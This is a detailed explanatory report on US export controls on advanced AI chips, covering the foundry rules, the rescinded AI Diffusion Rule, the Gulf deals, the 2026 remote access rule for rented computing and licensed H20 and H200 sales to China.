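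2. The exporter looks at how the manufacturer made it. The chip qualifies if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, such as American chip-design programs. It also qualifies if it comes from a plant in which an essential piece of equipment is itself the direct product of such technology. The chip does not have to contain a single American part.
3. If the chip passes both steps, it is subject to the EAR. Until January 2025 this also depended on where the chip was going or who had designed it. It now holds for every destination.
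4. The exporter then applies the tests of destination, headquarters, name and use, exactly as it would for a shipment from California. A Taiwanese-made chip for a Canadian buyer normally passes them all and needs no license.

The second step excludes almost no makers of advanced chips. TSMC's advanced lines depend on deposition, etching and inspection machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and no foundry has yet built a leading-edge line without American equipment. The rule applies in China for the same reason. In May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend AI chips were probably made in breach of the EAR, and that even using one could therefore be a violation.

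A 3A090 chip subject to the EAR remains so when it is built into a foreign-made board or server, according to National Law Review. When BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, which Morrison Foerster considers a major development. Without that scope, a server maker in a third country could have bought chips freely and sold the finished machines outside BIS's jurisdiction.

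American officials cannot inspect a factory in Taiwan without Taiwan's consent, and a Taiwanese company can dispute whether US law should apply to it. It complies mainly because BIS can fine it or, far worse, cut off its supply of American machines and spare parts. In 2020 BIS extended an earlier version of the rule to chips for Huawei, and TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September.

### The Sophgo case and the foundry rule

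TSMC nevertheless made large numbers of dies that ended up in Huawei's AI chips. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found a TSMC-made die in an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's main AI processor. TSMC told the US government and stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo was not on the Entity List at the time. It denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

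In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government officials as saying that TSMC had made more than two million such dies and that Huawei had them all. Huawei's next model, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so two million would be enough for about a million chips, before losses in packaging. A month later, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

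The case exposed a weakness in how the rules applied to foundries. BIS had already given them red flags for recognizing restricted designs in 2023, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reported. But whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends on its TPP, which a foundry making another company's design does not normally measure. The foundry relies on what the designer tells it, and a designer working for Huawei has a strong incentive to describe an AI accelerator as something else.

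In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security reversed the burden of proof. The foundry due diligence rule presumes that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process or better, or with non-planar transistors, is a 3A090.a chip for data centers. The foundry or packaging company has to overcome that presumption before it can treat the chip as anything less, and the 2025 rule gave it three ways to do so:

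- The designer is "approved", meaning that BIS has vetted it and put it on a list, or "authorized", a provisional status for designers from friendly countries.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company that BIS has approved verifies the transistor count, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* describes.

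The transistor count is a rough substitute for TPP that whoever packages the chip can check. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and an A100 has 54 billion, while most phone processors have had fewer than 30 billion.

To be authorized, a designer must be headquartered in Taiwan or a country in group A:1 or A:5, must not be located or have a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country, and must agree to send BIS information about its customers through the foundry, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, which covers the original rule. Under that rule, the status would have begun to lapse in April 2026, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer stays authorized only for 180 days after applying for approval.

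The November 2026 rule withdrew both transistor-count options when the designer, or its ultimate parent, is in D:1, D:4, D:5 or one of the five newly controlled countries. Such a designer now generally has to be approved or authorized. BIS also began requiring a license for all destinations for 3A090.a chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorized. The reasoning follows the Sophgo case, since a designer that deceives a foundry about its customer can also deceive it about other things.

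The change also affects companies with no connection to Huawei. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for Israeli designers, who cannot be authorized because Israel is in neither A:1 nor A:5. The United Arab Emirates joined A:5 in July 2026, so the wording of the definition allows a designer in Abu Dhabi to qualify but not one in Tel Aviv. BIS seems unlikely to have intended this.

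### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before it left office, the Biden administration announced a far more ambitious scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country and used exceptions and quotas to sort countries into three tiers.

The top tier was the United States and 18 close allies, among them Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, whose companies could buy chips more or less freely for use in those countries. The bottom tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, which stayed under a presumption of denial. All other countries, from India and Brazil to Poland, Switzerland and Singapore, were in the middle tier. Each had a cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. A government could double its country's cap by signing a security agreement with Washington.

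Small orders did not count toward the cap. A single customer could receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, which the White House equated to about 1,700 advanced processors, according to National Law Review. Large cloud companies could also build beyond the caps if BIS certified their security. An American company with the broadest certification had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

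The rule required a license for the parameters, or weights, of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, unless the developer had published the weights. The reasoning was that a buyer who obtains a finished model does not need the chips that trained it.

Companies had to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). Nvidia immediately criticized the rule as a misguided restriction on ordinary computing that would hand markets to foreign rivals. Microsoft accepted the security conditions but argued that countries with a quota would doubt America's reliability as a supplier and turn to China. The European Commission complained that the rule split the single market by putting 10 member states in the top tier and 17 in the middle tier.

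Quotas on Switzerland and Portugal were hard to defend as a measure against China, because few diversion cases ran through either country. The objection that middle-tier buyers would turn to Chinese chips was weaker in the short run, because Huawei could not make enough chips for its home market. And the quotas would have limited the growth of very large data centers serving Chinese customers from Southeast Asia, a problem BIS returned to in 2026.

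BIS announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the EAR. For eighteen months, exporters had to consult press releases and guidance to learn which parts of the worldwide license requirement to ignore. One result was the confusion over Chinese subsidiaries. The rule of November 2026 deleted the tiers, the control on model weights and the special certification for data centers.

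### The deals with the Gulf states

The Trump administration replaced quotas with negotiated deals, the largest with two countries in the old middle tier. During the President's visit in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed on an AI partnership built around a five-gigawatt data-center campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a preliminary version would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there. The same week, Nvidia announced it would supply Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, with several hundred thousand processors over five years, beginning with 18,000.

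The licenses came more slowly and covered fewer chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. At 54,000 TPP per chip, the National Law Review's figure for that generation, each license covered up to about 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a middle-tier country over three years. Commerce made the sales conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" overseen by BIS but did not publish the details.

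In July 2026 BIS went further for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the country out of D:4 and into A:5, the group for America's closest partners. For most goods this opened up new license exceptions. For AI chips, BIS kept the license requirement and exempted particular recipients:

- agencies of the UAE government, but not state-owned companies or contractors;
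- G42 and its cloud business Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

BIS also promised to look favorably on license applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. G42 and Core42 must become US companies by the April date or apply to keep their status. The rule does not explain this unusual condition further. In return for access, the UAE reaffirmed a commitment to match its purchases with investment in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026).

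Exempting a company from licensing gives up some control, because a license can cap the number of chips and specify how the buyer must guard them. Without a license, such terms apply only if a separate agreement sets them. Approved recipients are still subject to end-use and end-user controls, and BIS has an export control officer stationed in the UAE. But the published rule sets no volume limit or data-center security standard for the companies it names. Saudi Arabia has no such list of exempt companies, so Humain still needs licenses.

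Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrected press reports that AI hardware had become license-free for the whole UAE. Other law firms disagree about the origin of the UAE license requirement, which Holland & Knight presented as a new feature of the November rule and A&O Shearman traced to the July rule. The July text supports A&O Shearman, because BIS undertook in it to "continue enforcing" the requirement. Holland & Knight's description is still understandable, because for the strongest chips the July rule relied on the worldwide requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule. When BIS deleted that worldwide requirement in November, it had to name the UAE expressly to keep the same result.

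### Three hard cases

**A Singapore company with a Chinese founder** wants to buy 500 H200s. The founder's nationality is not one of the tests. Until November 2026, the seller needed a license if the company's headquarters were really in Shenzhen, but not if they were really in Singapore and the company had no Chinese parent. Now the seller needs a license either way because the chips are going to Singapore. BIS reviews the application on its merits if the company really has a Singapore headquarters and no Chinese parent. Otherwise, BIS presumes denial unless its easier policy for H200-class chips applies.

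A company that registers in Singapore while its managers and engineers stay in China is a more difficult case. BIS has tried to anticipate this for data-center customers. Under the remote access rule, an exporter must be able to show whether anyone located in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them, which BIS explained as a guard against "corporate restructurings or spinoffs". That description would cover a founder who runs the company from Hangzhou but not one who has moved to Singapore. Shortly before BIS acted, allegations of diversion against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia, had put such questions in the news.

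**An American cloud company's site in Malaysia** needs no license for its chips, provided that the exporter files the monthly reports. This exclusion depends on where the recipient is headquartered, so a Malaysian firm can own the building. It is less clear whether the exclusion applies if the Malaysian firm also owns the chips and the American company rents all of them. National Law Review summarizes the exclusion as covering an American "ultimate consignee or end user", and the cloud company might qualify as the end user. The UAE rule is stricter, because the consignee and every end user must be on the approved list. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, is not on that list, so its chips need a license in Abu Dhabi but not in Malaysia. In either country, the remote access rule covers any site, American or not, that rents enough computing power to Chinese companies.

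**A Chinese-designed chip made in Taiwan** could be a phone processor like Xiaomi's XRING O1, which has about 19 billion transistors and is made on TSMC's 3-nanometer process. Nobody would train a large model on it. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC or an approved packager could attest that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors and treat it as uncontrolled. Since November 2026, that option has not been available for chips from Chinese designers. Chinese designers cannot be authorized either, so Xiaomi would need BIS to approve it as a designer, or TSMC would need to apply for a license for what the rules presume to be a data-center AI chip. The presumption does not apply to Chinese designs made on TSMC's older 28-nanometer process, which uses planar transistors.

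## Renting controlled chips in data centers abroad

A developer in Shanghai needs a great many chips to train a model, but it does not have to own them or keep them in Shanghai. It can rent a cluster in Malaysia, send its code and training data there over the internet, and download the trained parameters a few weeks later. Until November 2026, many companies believed such rentals were lawful because BIS had written that services of this kind were outside the EAR. The remote access rule now requires a license for large rentals, and BIS has added that some earlier rentals had already required one.

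### Is renting an export?

The EAR cover goods, software and technology, and a company that rents out computing time transfers none of these. BIS drew that conclusion in an advisory opinion of January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. In a passage that WilmerHale quotes, BIS explained that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS likewise did not treat a foreigner's use of a program on an American server as an export, as long as the user could not download the code.

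That reading fits AI chips poorly, although it stays close to the text of the regulations. BIS restricts the chips because of the calculations they can do, and a renter can run the same calculations as an owner. Unlike an owner, a renter cannot take the hardware apart, hand it to the army or keep using it after the provider cuts off access. A rented chip is therefore a smaller security risk than a sold one, but it is about as useful for training a model.

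On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and issued guidance on cloud providers. It warned that a seller might need a license if it knew that a foreign provider would use the chips to train a Chinese company's models and that those models would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A companion document listed red flags, and National Law Review (2026) notes that BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial models, so Chinese companies continued to rent chips abroad.

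The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would settle the question by letting BIS restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips and other controlled technology through cloud services. BIS had pushed for the bill, and the House of Representatives passed it by a wide margin in January 2026, but WilmerHale reported in mid-November that it had not become law. If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

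When BIS was already issuing a license for chips, it could control their rental less contentiously by attaching conditions. Its conditions for selling H200s to China, published in January in the Federal Register (2026), require the recipient to screen its customers and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. Because a licensee must accept the license's terms, BIS didn't need a new theory of what counts as an export.

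### How Chinese companies came to rent abroad

According to National Law Review, demand for advanced chips fell in China after the October 2023 rule and rose in neighboring countries, where companies built data centers to serve Chinese customers. The customers included Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes the business as legal until BIS acted. One supplier, Megaspeed, rents out chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026).

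Most published figures for individual contracts come from unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company, had bought 32 racks of Nvidia GB200s, about 2,300 chips, for INF Tech of Shanghai to use. A month later, the Financial Times reported that Tencent had contracted through Datasection, a Japanese company, for most of about 15,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Osaka.

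The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that chips in overseas data centers could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. The forecast predates the rule, but it explains why Washington stopped treating rentals as a minor issue.

### The remote access rule, step by step

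The rule added section 744.24 to the EAR. Shipping chips to Japan does not by itself require a license, so if a Taiwanese server maker wants to sell machines to a data center in Osaka, whether it needs a license depends on who will use the machines.

The seller first checks how its product is classified. Section 744.24 covers processors in 3A090, computers in 4A090, their ".z" equivalents, and the related software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory shipped by itself. The EAR normally do not apply to a foreign-made product if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Morrison Foerster points out that a seller who knows of a prohibited use cannot rely on that rule, so a server maker with such knowledge cannot avoid the controls by building the American chips into a Taiwanese machine.

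Next comes the amount of computing power. The sale needs a license if companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country use, or are going to use, more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP" at the data center, whether directly or through someone else. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the controlled chips involved. For the H100:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 757.96$$

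A Chinese company can therefore use 757 H100s without triggering the requirement, and the 758th takes it over the line. A GB200 rack holds 72 chips of 36,000 TPP each:

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{72 \times 36{,}000} \approx 4.63$$

so the fifth rack exceeds the threshold. National Law Review worked out similar figures for other hardware.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the threshold |
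|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| GB200 rack (72 chips) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low". The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer receive more than twice that amount of computing power in a year without a license. INF Tech's 32 racks come to about 83 million TPP, almost seven times the threshold. A cluster at the threshold, about 95 servers with eight H100s each, draws about one megawatt, a tenth of the data center size that BIS told exporters in 2025 to look out for.

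A cluster of 757 chips is still enough to train a respectable model. DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. On 757 H800s, that would take about five months if nothing went wrong. A model that needed $10^{26}$ operations, the point at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's parameters, would take more than ten years at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier. So the threshold prevents developers from training a frontier model on rented chips in any useful time, but a competent developer could still stay a year or two behind.

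TPP is also a measure of speed, and the rule sets no limit on how long a rental lasts. A provider needs a license to rent a company 10,000 H100s for a week, but not to rent it 757 for five years, which gives the company almost twenty times as much computing.

The law firms disagree about whose use counts toward the total. WilmerHale describes BIS as adding up the access of all companies in scope, in which case ten Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would put a data center over the threshold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as applying to a single company and advises operators to track the total for each customer group. An operator with many small Chinese customers would be safer following WilmerHale's reading.

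The count also applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The link can be purely digital. Large cloud companies normally run their regions this way, so they may have to add up what their Chinese customers use in several countries. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the machines for those customers separate.

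### What the seller has to find out

The server maker needs a license only if it has "knowledge", in the EAR's broad sense, of the prohibited use. BIS expects it to obtain the results of the data center's checks on its own customers and to be able to produce them. If the data center cannot or will not supply them, BIS presumes that the server maker knew, unless the server maker resolves the doubt before shipping.

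This could also cause trouble for honest companies. A colocation operator rents out floor space, power and cooling for machines owned by others, and may not know who uses them. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, made this point about Malaysia in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* and added that confidentiality agreements bind most operators. Those operators may often be telling the truth when they answer "unable to provide".

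If the sale goes ahead without a license, the server maker must tell the Osaka operator in writing that it will need authorization before providing that much computing power to Chinese customers. BIS treats such a change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips stay in the same racks. The operator needs the license even if it had no part in the original export.

BIS allows no license exceptions but reviews the applications case by case, which is more lenient than its policy on direct sales. If Tencent's Japanese subsidiary wanted to buy 1,000 B200s and put them in Osaka, the application would face a presumption of denial. Renting the same chips from a Japanese owner would get a case-by-case review. The difference makes some sense, because an owner outside China can end the rental if the US government withdraws its permission.

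### Shopping feeds and existing customers

BIS excluded computing power that serves only a "commercial recommender system", the software that ranks products in an online shop or videos in a feed, because it did not think these systems posed the same security threat. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest things, so a tool that also writes advertisements or generates images does not qualify. The supplier must report the customer, the aggregate TPP and its own checks to BIS.

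The exclusion covers a large part of what ByteDance does, but the same chips that rank videos can also train language models. BIS will depend heavily on suppliers' reports, at least until it can check more directly how the chips are used. Katten also found that the exclusion conflicts with the preamble, where BIS states that data centers serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a license. That would defeat the exclusion for existing customers. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exclusion is available before relying on it.

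Data centers that were already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale observes that BIS did not identify which prohibition these licenses would lift. An operator in Osaka that bought its chips lawfully and has served Tencent since 2025 makes no new export, and its use of the chips does not change. The practical threat to such operators is that BIS will cut off their supply of new chips, which they could not survive for long.

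### The dispute over "for an entity"

The headquarters test of November 2023 applies to advanced chips "for an entity" based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Many companies took this to mean chips bought by a Chinese company or its subsidiary. BIS now says the phrase also covers chips in a data center where such a company is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user". It adds that companies in violation should submit a voluntary self-disclosure, which can reduce the penalty.

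As BIS reads it, this older control depends on the customer's share of the data center's capacity, while section 744.24 depends on the total computing power the customer uses. If a Chinese company uses 600 of the 1,000 H100s at a small site, it stays below section 744.24's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP but has more than half the capacity, so the chips needed a license under the 2023 wording. If it uses 2,000 of 20,000, it has only a tenth of the capacity but is far above the new threshold.

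National Law Review calls BIS's position retroactive because companies that followed the usual understanding for three years now learn that they were breaking the law. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past deployments "contestable". Both have good evidence. BIS had published opinions that computing services were outside the EAR. In the preamble to the October 2023 rule, it wrote that it was still considering how to respond to Chinese use of rented computing, which would be odd if the rule had just restricted much of that use. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that BIS's later decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule put the headquarters test in doubt. Even when BIS confirmed the test in May 2026, it let genuine data-center operators keep using their chips for the time being.

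BIS has a reasonable answer to part of this. The old opinions concerned the service that a cloud provider sells to its customer, while the 2023 text concerns the shipment of chips to the provider. If a company in Johor orders 5,000 chips for a building whose only tenant will be ByteDance, calling them chips for ByteDance is natural English. The argument gets weaker as the tenant's share falls toward half, and the 50% figure does not appear in the 2023 text, so no exporter could have known the threshold.

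The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties for an export violation, so it could still pursue shipments from the first day of the 2023 rule. A company that discloses a violation admits to something a court might decide was legal, but staying silent risks penalties if BIS investigates and wins in court. The law firm Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before disclosing anything, which is sound advice here even though law firms benefit from it.

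### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS calls section 744.24 "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese-headquartered company cannot receive advanced chips without a license, wherever it operates, so it should not be able to get the same computing power remotely. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the aim was to bring the protections for remote access into line with those for physical shipments.

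This is a persuasive policy argument, but it does not establish that Congress gave BIS the power. WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act, which concerns exports and transfers of items, covers a service that one foreign company provides to another. It cites BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS once shared this doubt. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) concludes that the controls now extend to "services provided through the use of items".

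BIS's authority to require a license looks strongest for new sales. It has long required licenses for goods that an exporter knows are going to a missile program or a nuclear plant, and a data center for Chinese customers is another forbidden end use. The authority is less secure when an operator that already owns its chips takes on a Chinese customer. BIS then has to argue that the operator has transferred the chips without moving or selling them, because the definition of an in-country transfer includes a change of end use. Requiring existing operators to get a license is the hardest to justify, because not even the use has changed.

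A court may not rule on any of this soon. Under the act, companies can't challenge BIS's rules on most of the usual grounds, so a ruling would more likely come after BIS tries to fine a company that refuses to settle. Nvidia and the cloud companies need licenses from BIS for much else and are reluctant to fight it in court.

### Three arrangements the rule handles differently

Section 744.24 does not cover a Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s in Oregon. National Law Review explains that a chip in an American data center has not been exported, and that an in-country transfer can only happen in a foreign country. Other controls still bar Americans from knowingly supporting Chinese military intelligence, but the new rule requires a license for a commercial training run in Osaka and not for the same run in Oregon. If the aim is to limit how much computing power Chinese developers can use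 for training, this is a large gap. It exists because BIS attached the license requirement to exports, and the Remote Access Security Act would probably allow BIS to close it. American providers may still hesitate to take advantage of the gap, given the political mood in Washington.

A Chinese company can avoid the license requirement in section 744.24 by splitting its rental among unconnected providers. Seven hundred H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 11.1 million, just under the threshold. A company that rents that many from each of five providers has 3,500 chips and 55 million TPP, and no single provider needs a license. Each provider must have at least 1,400 H100s in its data center, because a customer with more than half the capacity would fall under BIS's reading of the 2023 wording.

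Five separate clusters are less useful than one with the same total computing power, because training a large model across all of them means moving a great deal of data between cities. They still work well for running finished models, trying out several designs in parallel, or generating the practice answers that developers use in reinforcement learning. If the customer does connect them for one training run, BIS could argue that they have become linked data centers. The providers might not know about the connection, and it is hard to see how they could have had "knowledge" of it when they bought the chips. BIS has reserved the power to inform particular companies that they need a license, but it first has to find out about the arrangement.

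The rule covers a Singaporean company that rents 2,000 H100s in Osaka and trains a model for a client in Beijing. WilmerHale, Katten and Jones Day all read it that way, because it applies to computing power provided indirectly. All three also read it as covering customers that provide models to a Chinese company. Taken literally, that could include a developer in Singapore that trains a general-purpose model and later licenses it to a bank in Shanghai. It is unclear whether the rule applies if the developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download. BIS presumably does not want sellers to investigate every lab that releases an open model, but it has not made clear which cases are covered. Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment.

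### How China, Malaysia and Singapore reacted

Shares in Chinese cloud companies fell on 17 November, the day after BIS released the rule. Tencent reported its earnings the next day. The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue* reports that its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, expects no substantial effect on cloud revenue, because that business mainly runs finished models and can do so on domestic chips. However, according to CNA, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule would probably slow the training of the company's next model and that it "sets everyone back in China". He also expected it to speed up the development of Chinese chips.

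Lau's admission is fairly good evidence that Tencent relied on rented Nvidia chips for training, because he had a reason to reassure investors but did not do so about training. His prediction about Chinese chips is weaker evidence, because a Chinese executive would probably make it whether or not it was true. Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its plans for data centers abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences.

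China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November if the United States went ahead with the rule, and asked for talks. It argued that the rule broke understandings between the two countries' leaders and endangered the global chip supply, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026). The threat came days before Xi Jinping was due to host Donald Trump in Shenzhen. The rule took effect two days after the threat.

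Malaysia has more to lose than most countries because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-center investment since 2021. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply while he asked Washington to explain the licensing and the treatment of services to third parties. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that he planned to inform all 117 approved data-center projects once he had an answer. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the rule could take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's economic growth in 2027. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* describes this as a worst case, in which data centers lose six months of operation and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction.

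Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was less accommodating on 1 December, when he told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop Chinese or other investors from making chips in Malaysia for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He described the American condition as requiring that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States. The remote access rule does not require this, so he may have confused it with other trade talks. His consent also matters less than it sounds, because the license requirement binds Nvidia and its distributors whether or not Malaysia agrees.

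Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said the country does not enforce other states' export controls but would act against companies that used Singapore to evade them. He said it could also arrange for American officials to check how companies there use their chips. He distinguished between chips sold through Singapore and chips used there. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1% of the chips ended up being used in the country, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Checks inside Singapore can therefore verify only a small part of the trade that worries American officials.

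The effect on rentals will be hard to measure at first, partly because nobody has a full list of them. In late November, Malaysia's trade ministry still had no details from operators about their customers in China. It plans to make data centers declare any chips they hold that are subject to American controls, and the Digital Ministry expects to bring a data-center bill to parliament in 2027. The 90 days for existing operators will probably run out before either happens.

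## Licensed sales to China: the H20 and the H200

Chinese companies began renting chips abroad largely because they could not buy good ones at home. From the summer of 2025, the US government partly reopened direct sales by licensing exports of Nvidia's H20 and then its much more powerful H200, along with AMD's equivalents.

Licensing, unlike a ban, lets BIS choose the buyers, cap the number of chips and require the seller to check who uses them. Under President Trump, the government has also taken a share of the proceeds. But licensed chips reach China only if the Chinese government lets them in, and it has turned away most of those the US approved.

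### The H20 ban and its reversal

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter ending in April 2025, before the license requirement of 9 April stopped its sales to China. The US government said it imposed the requirement because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The requirement applied to every Chinese buyer, although Observer, an American news site, described it as a ban on using the H20 in supercomputing and military projects.

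There was no grace period, so Nvidia could not sell its inventory or fill pending orders. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said the H20 had no other buyers. Nvidia first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion but took $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials. It also could not ship $2.5 billion of H20 orders that quarter.

On 14 July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licenses after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the change to trade talks in which the United States wanted rare earth magnets from China. The license requirement stayed in place, and BIS began approving applications without having to rewrite any regulation.

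In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the US government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. He said he had asked for 20% and that Huang had talked him down. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected "15% or more" but had not published a regulation requiring it.

The arrangement cannot have raised much money. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, according to a summary of its earnings call by VectorShift, a software company. That is less than 0.1% of the $57 billion in revenue that Nvidia reported on the call itself (*NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, 2025). Even if all of those chips went to China under the deal, the government's 15% share would have been about $7.5 million.

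### Why the H20 did not sell

On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after the reversal, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden features that would let an outsider track the chip or switch it off. The agency offered no technical evidence with the summons, but it pointed to calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, which gave Chinese officials reason to find the allegation plausible. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

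Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* reports that Nvidia stopped production with about 700,000 chips for Chinese customers idle, many as finished dies at Amkor, an American packaging company. Together, the 700,000 chips would have had a TPP of about 1.66 billion, roughly the same as 105,000 H200s.

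In September the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had also told large technology firms to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product made for China. Chinese customs officers stepped up checks on Nvidia shipments that autumn. By the time Trump turned to the H200, Beijing had already shown it would refuse chips Washington was willing to sell.

### Why the H200 passes and the B200 fails

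Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the United States would receive 25% of the sales. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reported that Nvidia planned to ship an initial 40,000 to 80,000 chips from existing stock, to arrive before the Lunar New Year.

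The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into effect on 15 January 2026. To get case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit fills the gap that Nvidia had exploited with the H20, but it only affects how BIS reviews an application.

A 25% tariff took effect the same day. It applies to chips in two narrow performance bands, according to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*. The first covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. The second covers chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200. The table compares five chips with both sets of numbers, using the manufacturers' specifications.

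| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Under both limits for case-by-case review? | In a tariff band? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes | No |
| H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Yes | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | First |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes | Second |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No, above both | No |

The B200 exceeds the TPP limit by 71% and the bandwidth limit by 23%, and either excess alone would leave it under a presumption of denial. AMD's MI325X is only 0.4% below the TPP limit, so BIS presumably set that limit with the chip in mind.

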